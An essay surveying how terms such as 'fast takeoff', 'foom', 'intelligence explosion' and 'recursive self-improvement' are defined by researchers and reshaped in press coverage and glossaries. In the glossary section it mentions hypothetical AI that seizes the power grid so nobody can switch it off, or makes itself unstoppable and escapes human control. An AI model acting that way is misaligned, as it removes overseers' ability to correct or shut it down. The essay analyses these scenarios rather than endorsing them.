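A reply on the LessWrong copy of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows when this happens, assuming that AI can fully substitute for people. If people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing about 1 unit, so the total rose from 101 to 200 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall from a full doubling,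 so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the economy first doubles in a single year much earlier in AI's rise, when AI output goes from 12.5 units to 125 and total output goes from 112.5 to 225. AI had added only about an eighth to the economy in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this model, the label depends on whether AI output more than triples each year, and neither case involves a breakthrough or a jump in ability.

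### Trends, shares and services

Barnett's own entry in the list is "continuous takeoff", in which AI develops roughly as people would have predicted by extrapolating past progress. The idea comes from Katja Grace's work on technological discontinuities at the research group AI Impacts. Grace measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a score that usually rises by one point a year rises by 30 at once, that is a 30-year discontinuity.

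According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, the AI Impacts team looked at 38 historical trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. The team had chosen trends that might contain jumps, so its results don't show how common jumps are in general. One of the ten events was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but the first one that could make the crossing was much faster than any ship, so the record for crossing time fell abruptly. Progress was continuous if measured by aeroplanes but not if measured by crossing times, and whether AI progress is continuous will also depend on what is measured.

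"Continuous" doesn't mean slow either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander used the example of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Some readers of Barnett's earlier work preferred "gradual" or "incremental" for this reason. Another difficulty is choosing which trend to extrapolate. Someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution, but occasional changes of pace are normal in Hanson's longer history of growth.

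Several other entries in the list differ in substance:

- Tobias Baumann would measure a soft takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises. This avoids having to say when AI becomes "human-level", which Baumann thinks will happen at different times for different skills. The time need not be calendar time. It could be adjusted for how fast the economy or society is changing.
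- Eric Drexler expects many specialized AI services rather than one general system. Self-improvement then becomes a matter of degree, from the whole world working to improve a system to one system improving only itself.
- "No takeoff" is Barnett's name for the view that AI will never push economic growth very high, say above 30% in a year. It is compatible with superintelligent computers.
- In the "event horizon" view, which goes back to Vinge's singularity, there is a point after which our present models of progress stop working. Barnett calls this nearly the opposite of a continuous takeoff.

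Researchers have kept adding definitions since. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. Firms may take years longer to adopt the technology. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, by estimating how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year once AI has automated the intellectual work. On that measure, even the so-called "slow" view leads to an unrecognizable, science-fiction world within years of automated science.

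### One scenario, many labels

Now take a scenario in which AGI arrives in January 2032 and superintelligence in July 2033, 18 months later.

| Definition | What it depends on | Label for the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge's hard takeoff | Perhaps less than 100 hours | Not hard |
| Yudkowsky's foom | One AI outrunning the world, within two years or so | A foom if a single AI does it |
| Bostrom | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Moderate, if strong superintelligence follows within a few years |
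| Christiano | Order of the four-year and one-year doublings | Slow or fast, depending on output |
| Barnett's continuous takeoff | Fit with past trends | Continuous or not, depending on the trend |
| Baumann | Rise in AI's share of the economy | Unknown |
| Davidson | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Does not apply |

Davidson's takeoff would end at about the time this one begins, since an AI that can do all cognitive tasks is already an AGI. Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends mostly on events before 2032. The takeoff is slow if output doubled between 2028 and 2032, and fast if growth was still ordinary in 2032 and output then doubled within a year. One researcher could therefore call the scenario a foom, another moderate and a third slow while agreeing on everything that happens in it. A journalist who wrote "fast takeoff" without saying whose definition was meant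 would leave out most of the information.

### Arnold's complaint about "slow"

The 2022 post had already suggested giving up "fast" and "slow". In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made the case more bluntly in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Arnold thought that a smooth takeoff would on average finish sooner, for the reason already given, so people were using "slow" for the takeoff that might well finish first. He thought the term had wasted a great deal of time on LessWrong. He also expected policymakers who were just starting to follow AI to misread it as being about dates, with real consequences.

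This was a prediction, and Arnold offered to bet on it but cited no case of a policymaker making the mistake. The comments on the post gave some evidence that the words mislead. One reader had to read the post twice, then asked whether Arnold was using "slow" and "fast" to mean what the reader would call "soon" and "far away".

Arnold's preferred replacements were "smooth" and "sharp", which he had first suggested in response to Christiano's 2018 post. He was also happy with "soft" and "hard", which were older and less likely to be misheard as "short". His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they had too many syllables for people to keep using them.

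One commenter initially disagreed that "slow" was the wrong word, comparing a takeoff to taking an ice-cream cake to a party. A train journey can be faster than a drive and still arrive later, but the length of the journey determines whether the cake melts. The commenter conceded, however, that people will naturally hear "fast" as "soon" in a conversation about how soon AI will arrive, and came to think the terminology was bad. A later review of the post took "fast" to refer to the slope of the curve. It suggested using separate pairs of words, with "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for its onset.

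Others thought Arnold's new terms missed what they cared about. A takeoff can be smooth and still last only a year, so one reader wanted terms for duration, such as "long-duration takeoff". Arnold found that clumsy, and others pointed out that "short takeoff" sounds too much like "short timelines". Another reader complained that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all suggest ordinary people would have time to see what was happening and stay in control. This reader proposed "economic" for AI progress spread through the economy and "unilateral" for progress inside one closed system. The reply was that misleading terms are worth avoiding but that it isn't worth fighting over every political connotation, partly because there is no clear line between trying to be clear and trying to manipulate people.

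The most serious objection was that no pair of words is enough. One commenter pointed out that some people use "slow" for anything over six months and others for anything over ten years, and that they choose different start and end points. This commenter preferred to name both points and then estimate the time between them. They cared most about the time between senior officials realizing what is coming and AI systems first being able to take over the world if they tried, because governments could still do something unprecedented in that period. Someone else suggested stating the unit, as in "days-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". Another participant defended the old words as a scale, on which one takeoff can be faster than another without either being simply "fast".

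Of these, numbers with named endpoints seem best for anyone writing for the public. "About 18 months from AGI to superintelligence" is longer than "fast takeoff", but readers can understand it without knowing the history of the debate. Giving only a unit of time, such as months or years, would still be ambiguous, because a takeoff that lasts years when measured from 20% automation could include one that lasts months when measured from AGI.

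### The wider "intelligence explosion"

While "takeoff" was acquiring different meanings, people were also using "intelligence explosion" to mean more than the runaway process Good had in mind. The introduction to a podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’* (2026), describes it as "a period when AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically". Under this definition, an intelligence explosion could last a week or several years.

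Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They distinguish this "technology explosion" from an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories, but their title uses the older phrase to cover both.

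To show what a tenfold speedup would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People don't make decisions any faster in this scenario, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments should prepare in advance.

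They argue that combined research effort would rise sharply once AI matches the total research effort of humans. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI companies were increasing their computing power for running models about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of computing power could run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model as a year earlier. Together, these trends allow the "AI population" to grow about 25-fold a year.

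Progress would rise much less than effort, because new ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Using a standard type of economic growth model, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to get 10,000, to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

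The weakest step is the allowance for experiments, a factor of ten that rests on judgement. If laboratories and clinical trials hold research back more than that, extra thinking will produce much less progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere, and that AI could design far better experiments. But it is unclear how much a century's worth of mathematics would change daily life.

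The conservative scenario also leaves out the feedback loop that the term "intelligence explosion" originally referred to. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI systems improving AI software would produce accelerating progress. Their scenario of a century's progress in a decade doesn't depend on this, because ordinary growth in computing power and efficiency would provide enough research effort. A writer who follows their usage can therefore call ten years of rapid progress an "explosion" even if it involves no runaway self-improvement, although MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a much faster explosion is possible.

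MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the arrival date separately. They think AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades of 2025, and perhaps well within one. Their ten years of compressed progress could start in 2028, for example, or 2044.

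## Articles and interviews that carried the terms to a general public

In June 2008, the month of Hanson and Yudkowsky's first exchange, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity. Glenn Zorpette wrote in the magazine's *The Singularity* (2008) that it would begin shortly after engineers build the first computer more intelligent than a person. Machines would then design smarter machines, producing each new generation "in weeks or days rather than decades or years". That is the time for one generation, so twenty generations at a week each would take nearly five months.

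Vinge wrote an essay for IEEE Spectrum, and Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* brought it to a wider audience. The post explained "hard takeoff" as a very rapid transformation rather than "a gentle, gradual shift". In the quoted passage, a research group's experiment finally works and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Vinge argued that this was possible because malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already spread very fast, and because early humans had changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could.

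Gizmodo said the singularity would "probably" be a hard takeoff. In the passage it quoted, Vinge wrote that the breakthrough would "probably" come from deliberate research, but he wrote only of the "possibility" of a hard takeoff. The summary was still close to his views, since he had called a hard takeoff plausible and even likely in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). But Gizmodo presented the alternative, a takeoff lasting years, only as the less likely outcome.

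Hanson also wrote an article for the issue. The printed version opened with the statement that he expected a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson called this a bit too bold and posted the opening from the last draft he had sent, in which he wrote that such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

The issue also included a critique by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who objected to simply extending exponential growth to its logical conclusion. The subtitle of *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) called the resulting story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". *The singularity*, a post on the blog kottke.org, recommended the issue and asked when the singularity would come and from what field. It described the subject as the idea of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was better known for the dates he predicted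 than for any view about takeoff speed.

### Kurzweil on the cover of TIME

A TIME cover story by Lev Grossman (2011) brought Kurzweil's dates to a much larger audience in February 2011. The same day, The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) reported that a fringe topic had gone mainstream.

Grossman quoted Good's definition of the "intelligence explosion" and explained the mechanism clearly. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity about fifteen years later, in 2045. That would count as a soft takeoff, although Kurzweil's end point was unusually high. He expected the AI created by 2045 to amount to a billion times all human intelligence, so it would presumably have passed Bostrom's end point, humanity's combined ability, some time earlier.

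Neither "takeoff" nor "foom" appears in Grossman's story, even though he described the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Grossman wrote that strong AI, if it happened, would arrive "gradually, bit by bit", but in the later future Kurzweil described, every hour brings a century's worth of scientific breakthroughs. That is about 876,000 times the ordinary pace, compared with ten times for MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade. The story therefore covered a gradual arrival, a fifteen-year gap and a very fast final pace without separate terms for them.

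### Tim Urban's village idiot

In January 2015, Tim Urban published *The AI Revolution*, a long essay illustrated with stick figures, on the blog Wait But Why. Urban (2015) put "An Intelligence Explosion" under the heading "The Road From AGI to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), so the essay separated reaching human level from going beyond it. Knowledge at Wharton named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has made an audio version of the essay.

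*Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a short version of the explanation. In it, an AI at the level of a "village idiot" sets out to improve its own intelligence. Once it reaches Einstein's level, it "has an easier time", makes bigger leaps, and is soon smarter than any human.

The claim that a smarter AI "has an easier time" improving itself is doubtful, because the improvements may get harder faster than the AI gets smarter. Good's essay has the same gap. The comparison of the village idiot with Einstein makes the gap harder to notice, because everyone knows Einstein would be better at physics.

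Later that year the New Yorker ran *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). Its subtitle was a question about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction", and either outcome could follow a takeoff of any speed.

### From "singularity" to "recursive self-improvement"

The next surge of public attention came in 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". General readers might still have wanted the word "singularity" explained. In July, Black (2023) asked in *AI singularity* who had invented the word. The article's summary line was that nobody really knew when or if superintelligence would materialize.

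Meanwhile, people close to the AI companies were describing self-improvement in less exotic terms. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a company running automated researchers equivalent to more than 100,000 times its few hundred human ones. They would only have to speed up an existing trend. Better algorithms were increasing effective computing power by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers might add five or more orders of magnitude in one year, which would be a decade of progress at the existing rate. He called this recursive self-improvement with "no sci-fi required".

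By early 2026 AI companies were using the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for their current work. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that RSI "in the broadest sense" was already happening. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeated the remark, along with TIME's figure that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote of RSI, "We are not there yet".

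The two statements are compatible because Hubinger was counting any AI help with building AI, while Favaro and Clark meant a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. A reporter could quote either one accurately, but readers could get opposite impressions of how far Anthropic had got depending on which one they saw.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) moved between two senses of self-improvement within a few lines. It quoted Good on ultraintelligent machines designing better machines, then wrote that "this 'recursive self-improvement' may already be underway", because people had used AI in AI design for years. Good's machine was already far smarter than people and did the designing itself. Semafor did add that humans were still in the loop. Scientific American was more careful, saying that Good's runaway systems "aren't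 here yet" but that self-improving computers already exist in narrow domains.

Coverage increased over the summer. On 30 July the German magazine Der Spiegel put "foom" in a headline. On 6 August Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described labs and investors organizing around a self-improvement loop that might be starting to close. A day later, TIME published Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026), which used both "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". In the standfirst, TIME said that the people building AI feared progress would soon "accelerate violently" and asked whether to believe them. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, said in a short notice of the same title (2026) that its own Helen Toner was among TIME's sources. TIME returned to the subject in October with Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light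 on the Secretive Race* (2026).

TIME covered self-improving machines in 2011 and again in 2026. The first article focused on a futurist and his charts, while the second described what two companies were doing in their offices.

### One wire story, two headlines

Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay explained recursive self-improvement (RSI) to newspaper readers in an Associated Press story on 19 September 2026. Fortune ran it as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) and ABC News as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). They explained that companies define the term differently, which most coverage left out. Some companies count any feedback from AI into model development, and others count only full autonomy.

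Articles also quoted people who stressed different senses of the terms. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, described AI designing one version after another and getting faster as it does more of the work. He said this was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He thought the fear was mostly that a runaway superintelligence would come out of that process.

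Fortune took its headline from Aguirre. ABC's headline continued "Leading labs say the scenario is near", a stronger claim than the story made. Huamani and Ortutay reported that developers said the technology was approaching RSI, but also wrote that Anthropic had not said how close it was to full autonomy. OpenAI had a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but said that "rapid RSI" was not necessarily something to pursue.

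The AP story began with the "prospect" of models teaching themselves, which "appears ever closer to reality". *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?* (2026), published the same day in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, opens with a very similar sentence but says RSI is "now turning into a reality" because AI models "started teaching themselves". The rewrite presented the prospect as something that had already happened, although nothing new had occurred between the two stories.

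### Smith's introduction and Clark's lecture

Eight days later the economics blogger Noah Smith published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026), a guest essay by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. In his introduction, Smith wrote that many people in the AI world believed self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM", which would create a technological Singularity. He linked this event to Vinge's science fiction and described Naam as sceptical of "the 'FOOM' of Vernor Vinge novels".

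Smith treated fast takeoff and foom as one thing. Scott Alexander had already done the same in 2022, writing "fast takeoff (ie sudden FOOM)" in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The two differ, though, because many firms could together produce a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, while Yudkowsky's foom requires one AI to get far ahead of everyone else.

Naam's own opening was more careful about time, describing the theory as a surge to superintelligence "in a year, months, or even days" before arguing that the feedback loop is too weak to produce one. Two months later Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, left out the longer timescales, describing the explosion in Vinge's stories as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" past some threshold. He added that almost every AI safety discussion he heard or read was about "this sort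 of event".

On 17 October 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the oldest of these terms when he told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He published the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

Clark defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely. His main prediction to the audience was that the whole pace of science would increase "in the coming years".

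Vinge would probably have called that a soft takeoff, since it would last years and listeners could reasonably dispute whether it had started. Clark also quoted Vinge's 1993 description of "a point where our models must be discarded", then forecast what would happen to software, biology and robotics, which he could not have done if the old models really had to be discarded. He seems to have meant the milder part of Vinge's idea, a large acceleration, but a journalist who reported only "the singularity is here" would have conveyed the stronger claim.

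| Date | Piece | Main terms | People it quoted or drew on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2008 | IEEE Spectrum | Singularity | Vinge, Hanson, Nordmann and others |
| 2008 | Gizmodo | Singularity, hard takeoff | Vinge |
| February 2011 | TIME | Singularity, intelligence explosion | Kurzweil, Good, Vinge |
| May 2026 | Semafor | Intelligence explosion, RSI | Good |
| August 2026 | Booth | RSI, intelligence explosion | Toner, among others |
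| September 2026 | Fortune (AP) | RSI | Aguirre, Thickstun, AI companies |
| September 2026 | Smith's introduction to Naam | RSI, fast takeoff, FOOM | Vinge |
| October 2026 | Clark | Singularity | Vinge |

### Did "foom" ever get out?

"Foom" appeared in a headline in *Der Spiegel*, Germany's best-known news magazine. The article, which has been unofficially translated into English as *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), correctly traced the word to 2008 and identified it as a sound effect. But Schlak put the word in quotation marks, as Smith did, explained it only once, as a dramatic rise in performance, and used "recursive self-improvement" nearly everywhere else.

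Writers on the forums where "foom" started use it as an ordinary noun, though they still disagree about what it means. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines it as going from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilization in "only days or hours", while *Foom & Doom 1* defines it as a "sharp localized takeoff". So the word is still used mostly by insiders, and other writers borrow it to add colour.

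RSI caught on much better. In September 2026 it appeared in the title of Zeteo's glossary *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026), and Huxiu's Chinese article *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026) introduced it as the industry's new buzzword after AGI. One likely reason is that AI companies use the term in reports and job advertisements, which journalists can quote. It also names a process that can be partly under way, which makes it easier than "foom" to use in reports of progress.

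Articles chosen because they contain these terms can show that a usage existed by a certain date and how a particular writer used a particular source. Measuring how common the terms are, or how many AI stories never mention them, would require a count across a large news archive that excluded unrelated uses of "takeoff", such as those in aviation. The chosen articles also can't show whether readers understood the terms.

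### What fell away

The main disagreement in 2008 was whether a takeoff would be local or spread out, and popular accounts dropped this question more thoroughly than any other part of the debate. Readers could easily miss it even in Bostrom's book. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson discussed Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff, where the line for humanity's combined ability stays flat while one project's ability rises past it. He inferred that the project must be sharing nothing with the rest of the world, and that the tools everyone else can buy must have stopped improving.

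Press explanations of an intelligence explosion are worded as though a single AI would bring it about. In Schlak's version, "an AI model" programs a better copy of itself, which programs a better one. Urban also describes a single AI. Neither mentions competitors, who might be copying the results or be three months behind. An account of an industry speeding itself up would have to include several firms, and would raise different worries, such as whether any government could get all of them to slow down.

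Some popular coverage gave a duration for the takeoff, such as Zorpette's weeks or days, Vinge's hours or Naam's "a year, months, or even days". Other coverage was vaguer: Schlak's standfirst described AI surpassing humans "within a short time", and Aguirre told the AP that the process "gets faster". Both descriptions fit Vinge's hours and MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade equally well. Schlak also reported estimates from the computer scientist Jeff Clune, a co-founder of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, who gave self-improving AI a chance of about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune was estimating when such a system would exist, and Schlak included no estimate of how long the foom would take.

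Conditions are the easiest part of a forecast to cut, because a sentence reads better without them. Favaro and Clark wrote that the trend pointed to recursive self-improvement (RSI) if taken far enough "and given enough compute", that RSI was not inevitable, and that it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Schlak reported the warning and noted that nobody had achieved RSI yet, but didn't mention that it would need enough compute or that it was not inevitable.

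Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* keeps the conditions in its explanation without making it dull. It follows Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, through the same scenario, starting with "suppose". If AI can do research at the level of a top human scientist, a company could run thousands or millions of copies, whereas today perhaps a few dozen people drive the biggest advances. Transformer compares this to replacing one family of researchers with a city the size of New York. In the next step, each generation designs a better one "in theory", and capabilities "could" soar.

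### Salvaggio on the "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is in "recursive self-improvement". Salvaggio's answer starts with the way developers made recent models good at code and mathematics, which was to train them on tasks where a computer can check the answer and reward whatever text led to correct answers. Better scores on such tasks don't show that a model can do the other parts of research, such as deciding which question is worth asking.

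Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and evaluate the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where a closed loop amplifies noise. He thinks recursion would need variety, which a swarm of agents with the same training has little of.

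On this view, "self" covers several parts, including the model, the software around it, the automatic graders and the people who choose the goals. Each loop works only as well as the signal that replaces human judgement in it. This returns to the 2008 question of how local the improvement would be. The AI Yudkowsky imagined, rewriting its own code in a basement, was clearly improving itself, but if the thing that improves is a company with thousands of staff and a supply chain, the process looks more like the economy Hanson described.

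One experiment on current models can't show that later ones will fail the same way, and models have been improving quickly at many other things. But the diagnosis has support from Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. He told Der Spiegel that humans still decide which code the AI should improve and that the real gap is "verification".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees on this point. In the essay that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research can be checked the way mathematics can, so the training that made models superhuman at mathematics should also work for AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, although he has long argued that today's models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. The two sides could settle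 much of this disagreement by checking whether AI gets better at choosing research questions, which is harder to grade than code.

### Science fiction, sales talk and the companies' reply

Other critics object to the whole vocabulary. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) argues that such terms distort how people understand computer systems and derail policy. Sinha's example is President Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI should be renamed "super intelligence". Under that definition, the takeoff has already happened, because today's AI counts as superintelligence.

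George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, recalls in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that he read Yudkowsky and concluded a "recursive self improvement hard takeoff" was coming. His view changed after he had to ship hardware. He mentions a novel in which the hard takeoff works because the AI discovers a quantum trick for manipulating matter, and points out that building real machines means waiting three months for a chip and three weeks for a boat from China. This is a good objection to a takeoff that needs factories within days, but a weaker one to a takeoff that happens in software first.

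The charge of self-promotion is common too. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. According to Huxiu's article, safety concerns also benefit the leading companies commercially. Only they can afford safety audits, which keeps smaller rivals out, and they say that defending against dangerous AI requires stronger AI, so every warning also becomes a reason to buy more chips. Salvaggio, writing two days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, noted that the company had commissioned METR's recent report on its progress and had redacted the evidence METR considered most useful.

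Those are good reasons to want outside evidence, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Huxiu points out that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who dismisses the doom talk, also has a motive, since he would lose chip sales if governments limited training. Huxiu also concedes that RSI isn't baseless. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) rejects the charlatan theory because many well-informed people with good forecasting records take these ideas seriously. *Hyster-AI* (Higgins, 2026) calls the fears a panic with no basis in reality, yet grants that RSI is "concerning" on the face of it.

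The companies' best reply is that they are describing their own work. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" meant that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

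The companies' figures are enough to answer anyone who says recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the broad sense is science fiction. They are much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because hours of running time and lines of code measure how much the agents do, not how much faster the next model arrives. Der Spiegel also reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check the AI's code line by line. Williams separates the direction of AI from its speed and scale, and the figures are mostly about direction.

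## Glossary definitions in the popular press

Many readers learn a word like "foom" from a single glossary entry of a sentence or two. A definition of "fast takeoff" needs a starting point, an end point and a rough duration. Popular glossaries often leave out at least one of these and instead describe how a takeoff would happen or how badly it might end.

### CNET's definition of "foom"

The technology site CNET publishes a list of AI terms for general readers. In *Your AI Glossary*, a version written for 2026, Khan and Skillings give "fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" as other names for foom. By their definition, foom means that once anyone builds an AGI, "it might already be too late to save humanity".

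CNET's definition of foom describes an outcome rather than a speed. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in three days, stayed under human control and cured many diseases, Vinge would have called this a hard takeoff and Bostrom a fast one, but it wouldn't fit CNET's definition, because humanity would be fine. If the first AGI seized the power grid on its first day, so that nobody could ever switch it off, but took forty years to become superintelligent, Bostrom would call the takeoff slow, yet it would fit CNET's definition.

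The textbook from CeSIA explains the argument behind the entry. In a fast takeoff, people "might only get one chance to get things right", because they would have no time to fix safety problems after the AI starts improving itself. If their safety measures then fail, it is too late. CNET's definition includes this conclusion without saying that it depends on the takeoff being fast and the safety measures failing.

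Some researchers want a measure of speed that reflects this worry. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, critics of Bostrom's use of clock time have proposed comparing a takeoff with the amount of work needed to align AI systems, although that is harder to measure. Even this comparison would not show whether people will finish the work in time.

CNET's wording also encourages readers to mistake a forecast of when AGI will arrive for a forecast of when the catastrophe will happen. If everything is lost the moment someone builds an AGI, the length of the takeoff doesn't matter, and a reader who knew only this definition would have no reason to ask how long governments would have to react.

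The same glossary has a better definition of a fast takeoff under "AI safety", where Khan and Skillings write that AI "could progress suddenly to a super intelligence", which covers both the speed and the end point. Their entry for AGI has a different problem, because it describes a system that already performs tasks much better than people and improves its own capabilities. By that definition, part of the takeoff would be over before AGI arrived.

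CNET could fix the mistake without making the definition longer. It could keep the list of synonyms and replace the sentence after it with "The idea that AI could go from human level to far beyond it within months or less." Both sentences are 17 words long.

### How the entry survived the updates

The definition of "foom" is older than the 2026 version. Khan's *ChatGPT Glossary*, an earlier version with 50 terms, has the same wording except for one extra "that". Between the two versions, CNET dropped eight entries, including Microsoft Bing and Perplexity, and added twelve, including "slop", "vibe coding" and "claw" (an AI agent that works through the files on a user's computer). CNET also rewrote the entry on hallucination and shortened the one on paperclips.

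Mistakes can survive in such lists even when they are easy to spot. The 50-term version mentions GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but its entry on Google Gemini still describes ChatGPT as having no data after 2021 and no connection to the internet. ChatGPT could search the web by then, so anyone who used it could have noticed the error, but few readers would know enough to question the definition of foom.

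Other sites then spread the list. BusinessGhana republished a version as *ChatGPT Glossary 41 AI Terms that Everyone Should Know*, and the blog beSpacific shared CNET's *ChatGPT Glossary* when it had 53 terms. Another copy has 61 terms.

*ChatGPT Glossary* (2024), a blog's 44-term copy of an earlier glossary, replaces words with synonyms. "Autocomplete on steroids" has become "a superpowered version of autocomplete", and pictures of giant robots based on "country of origin" are now based on "nation of origin". Someone can reword a glossary this way without understanding the terms, so they can repeat a wrong definition in new words, and correcting the original would not correct the copies.

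### When the mechanism stands in for the speed

*What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer published by Axios on 22 September 2026, defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. The definition describes a mechanism and correctly gives no duration.

Scribner's definition excludes AI that helps human engineers, and the article concluded that RSI "isn't here yet". It traced the idea back to Good and quoted his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Scribner also wrote that reaching RSI would not be dangerous by itself, and that the fear was of rogue AI agents combined with a lack of human control.

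The framing was much more alarming. The headline was about why some people feared RSI could "trigger an AI doomsday", the opening described AI "learning to make itself unstoppable", and the illustration was a bomb made of circuitry. A reader who skimmed the page would see the feared outcome before the definition, and would probably miss the sentence distinguishing the two.

*AI terminology*, an online glossary for people new to AI risk, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a scenario in which an AI can "rapidly and repeatedly" improve its own cognitive abilities, which would make slow RSI a contradiction. But according to AISafety.info, RSI could be gradual, or at least start that way. So if a company announces that its AI is helping to build the next version, a reader with the first definition would expect very fast progress, while a reader with the second would still have to ask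 how fast the progress was.

### Several terms under one heading

TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has no entry for "takeoff" or "foom". Its entry on the intelligence explosion describes an AI that reaches a certain level of intelligence, gains power over its own training and rapidly improves itself. TIME adds that humans lose control in most versions of the idea and go extinct in many. "Most" is hard to check without a list of versions, but the entry does define the term before describing the outcome.

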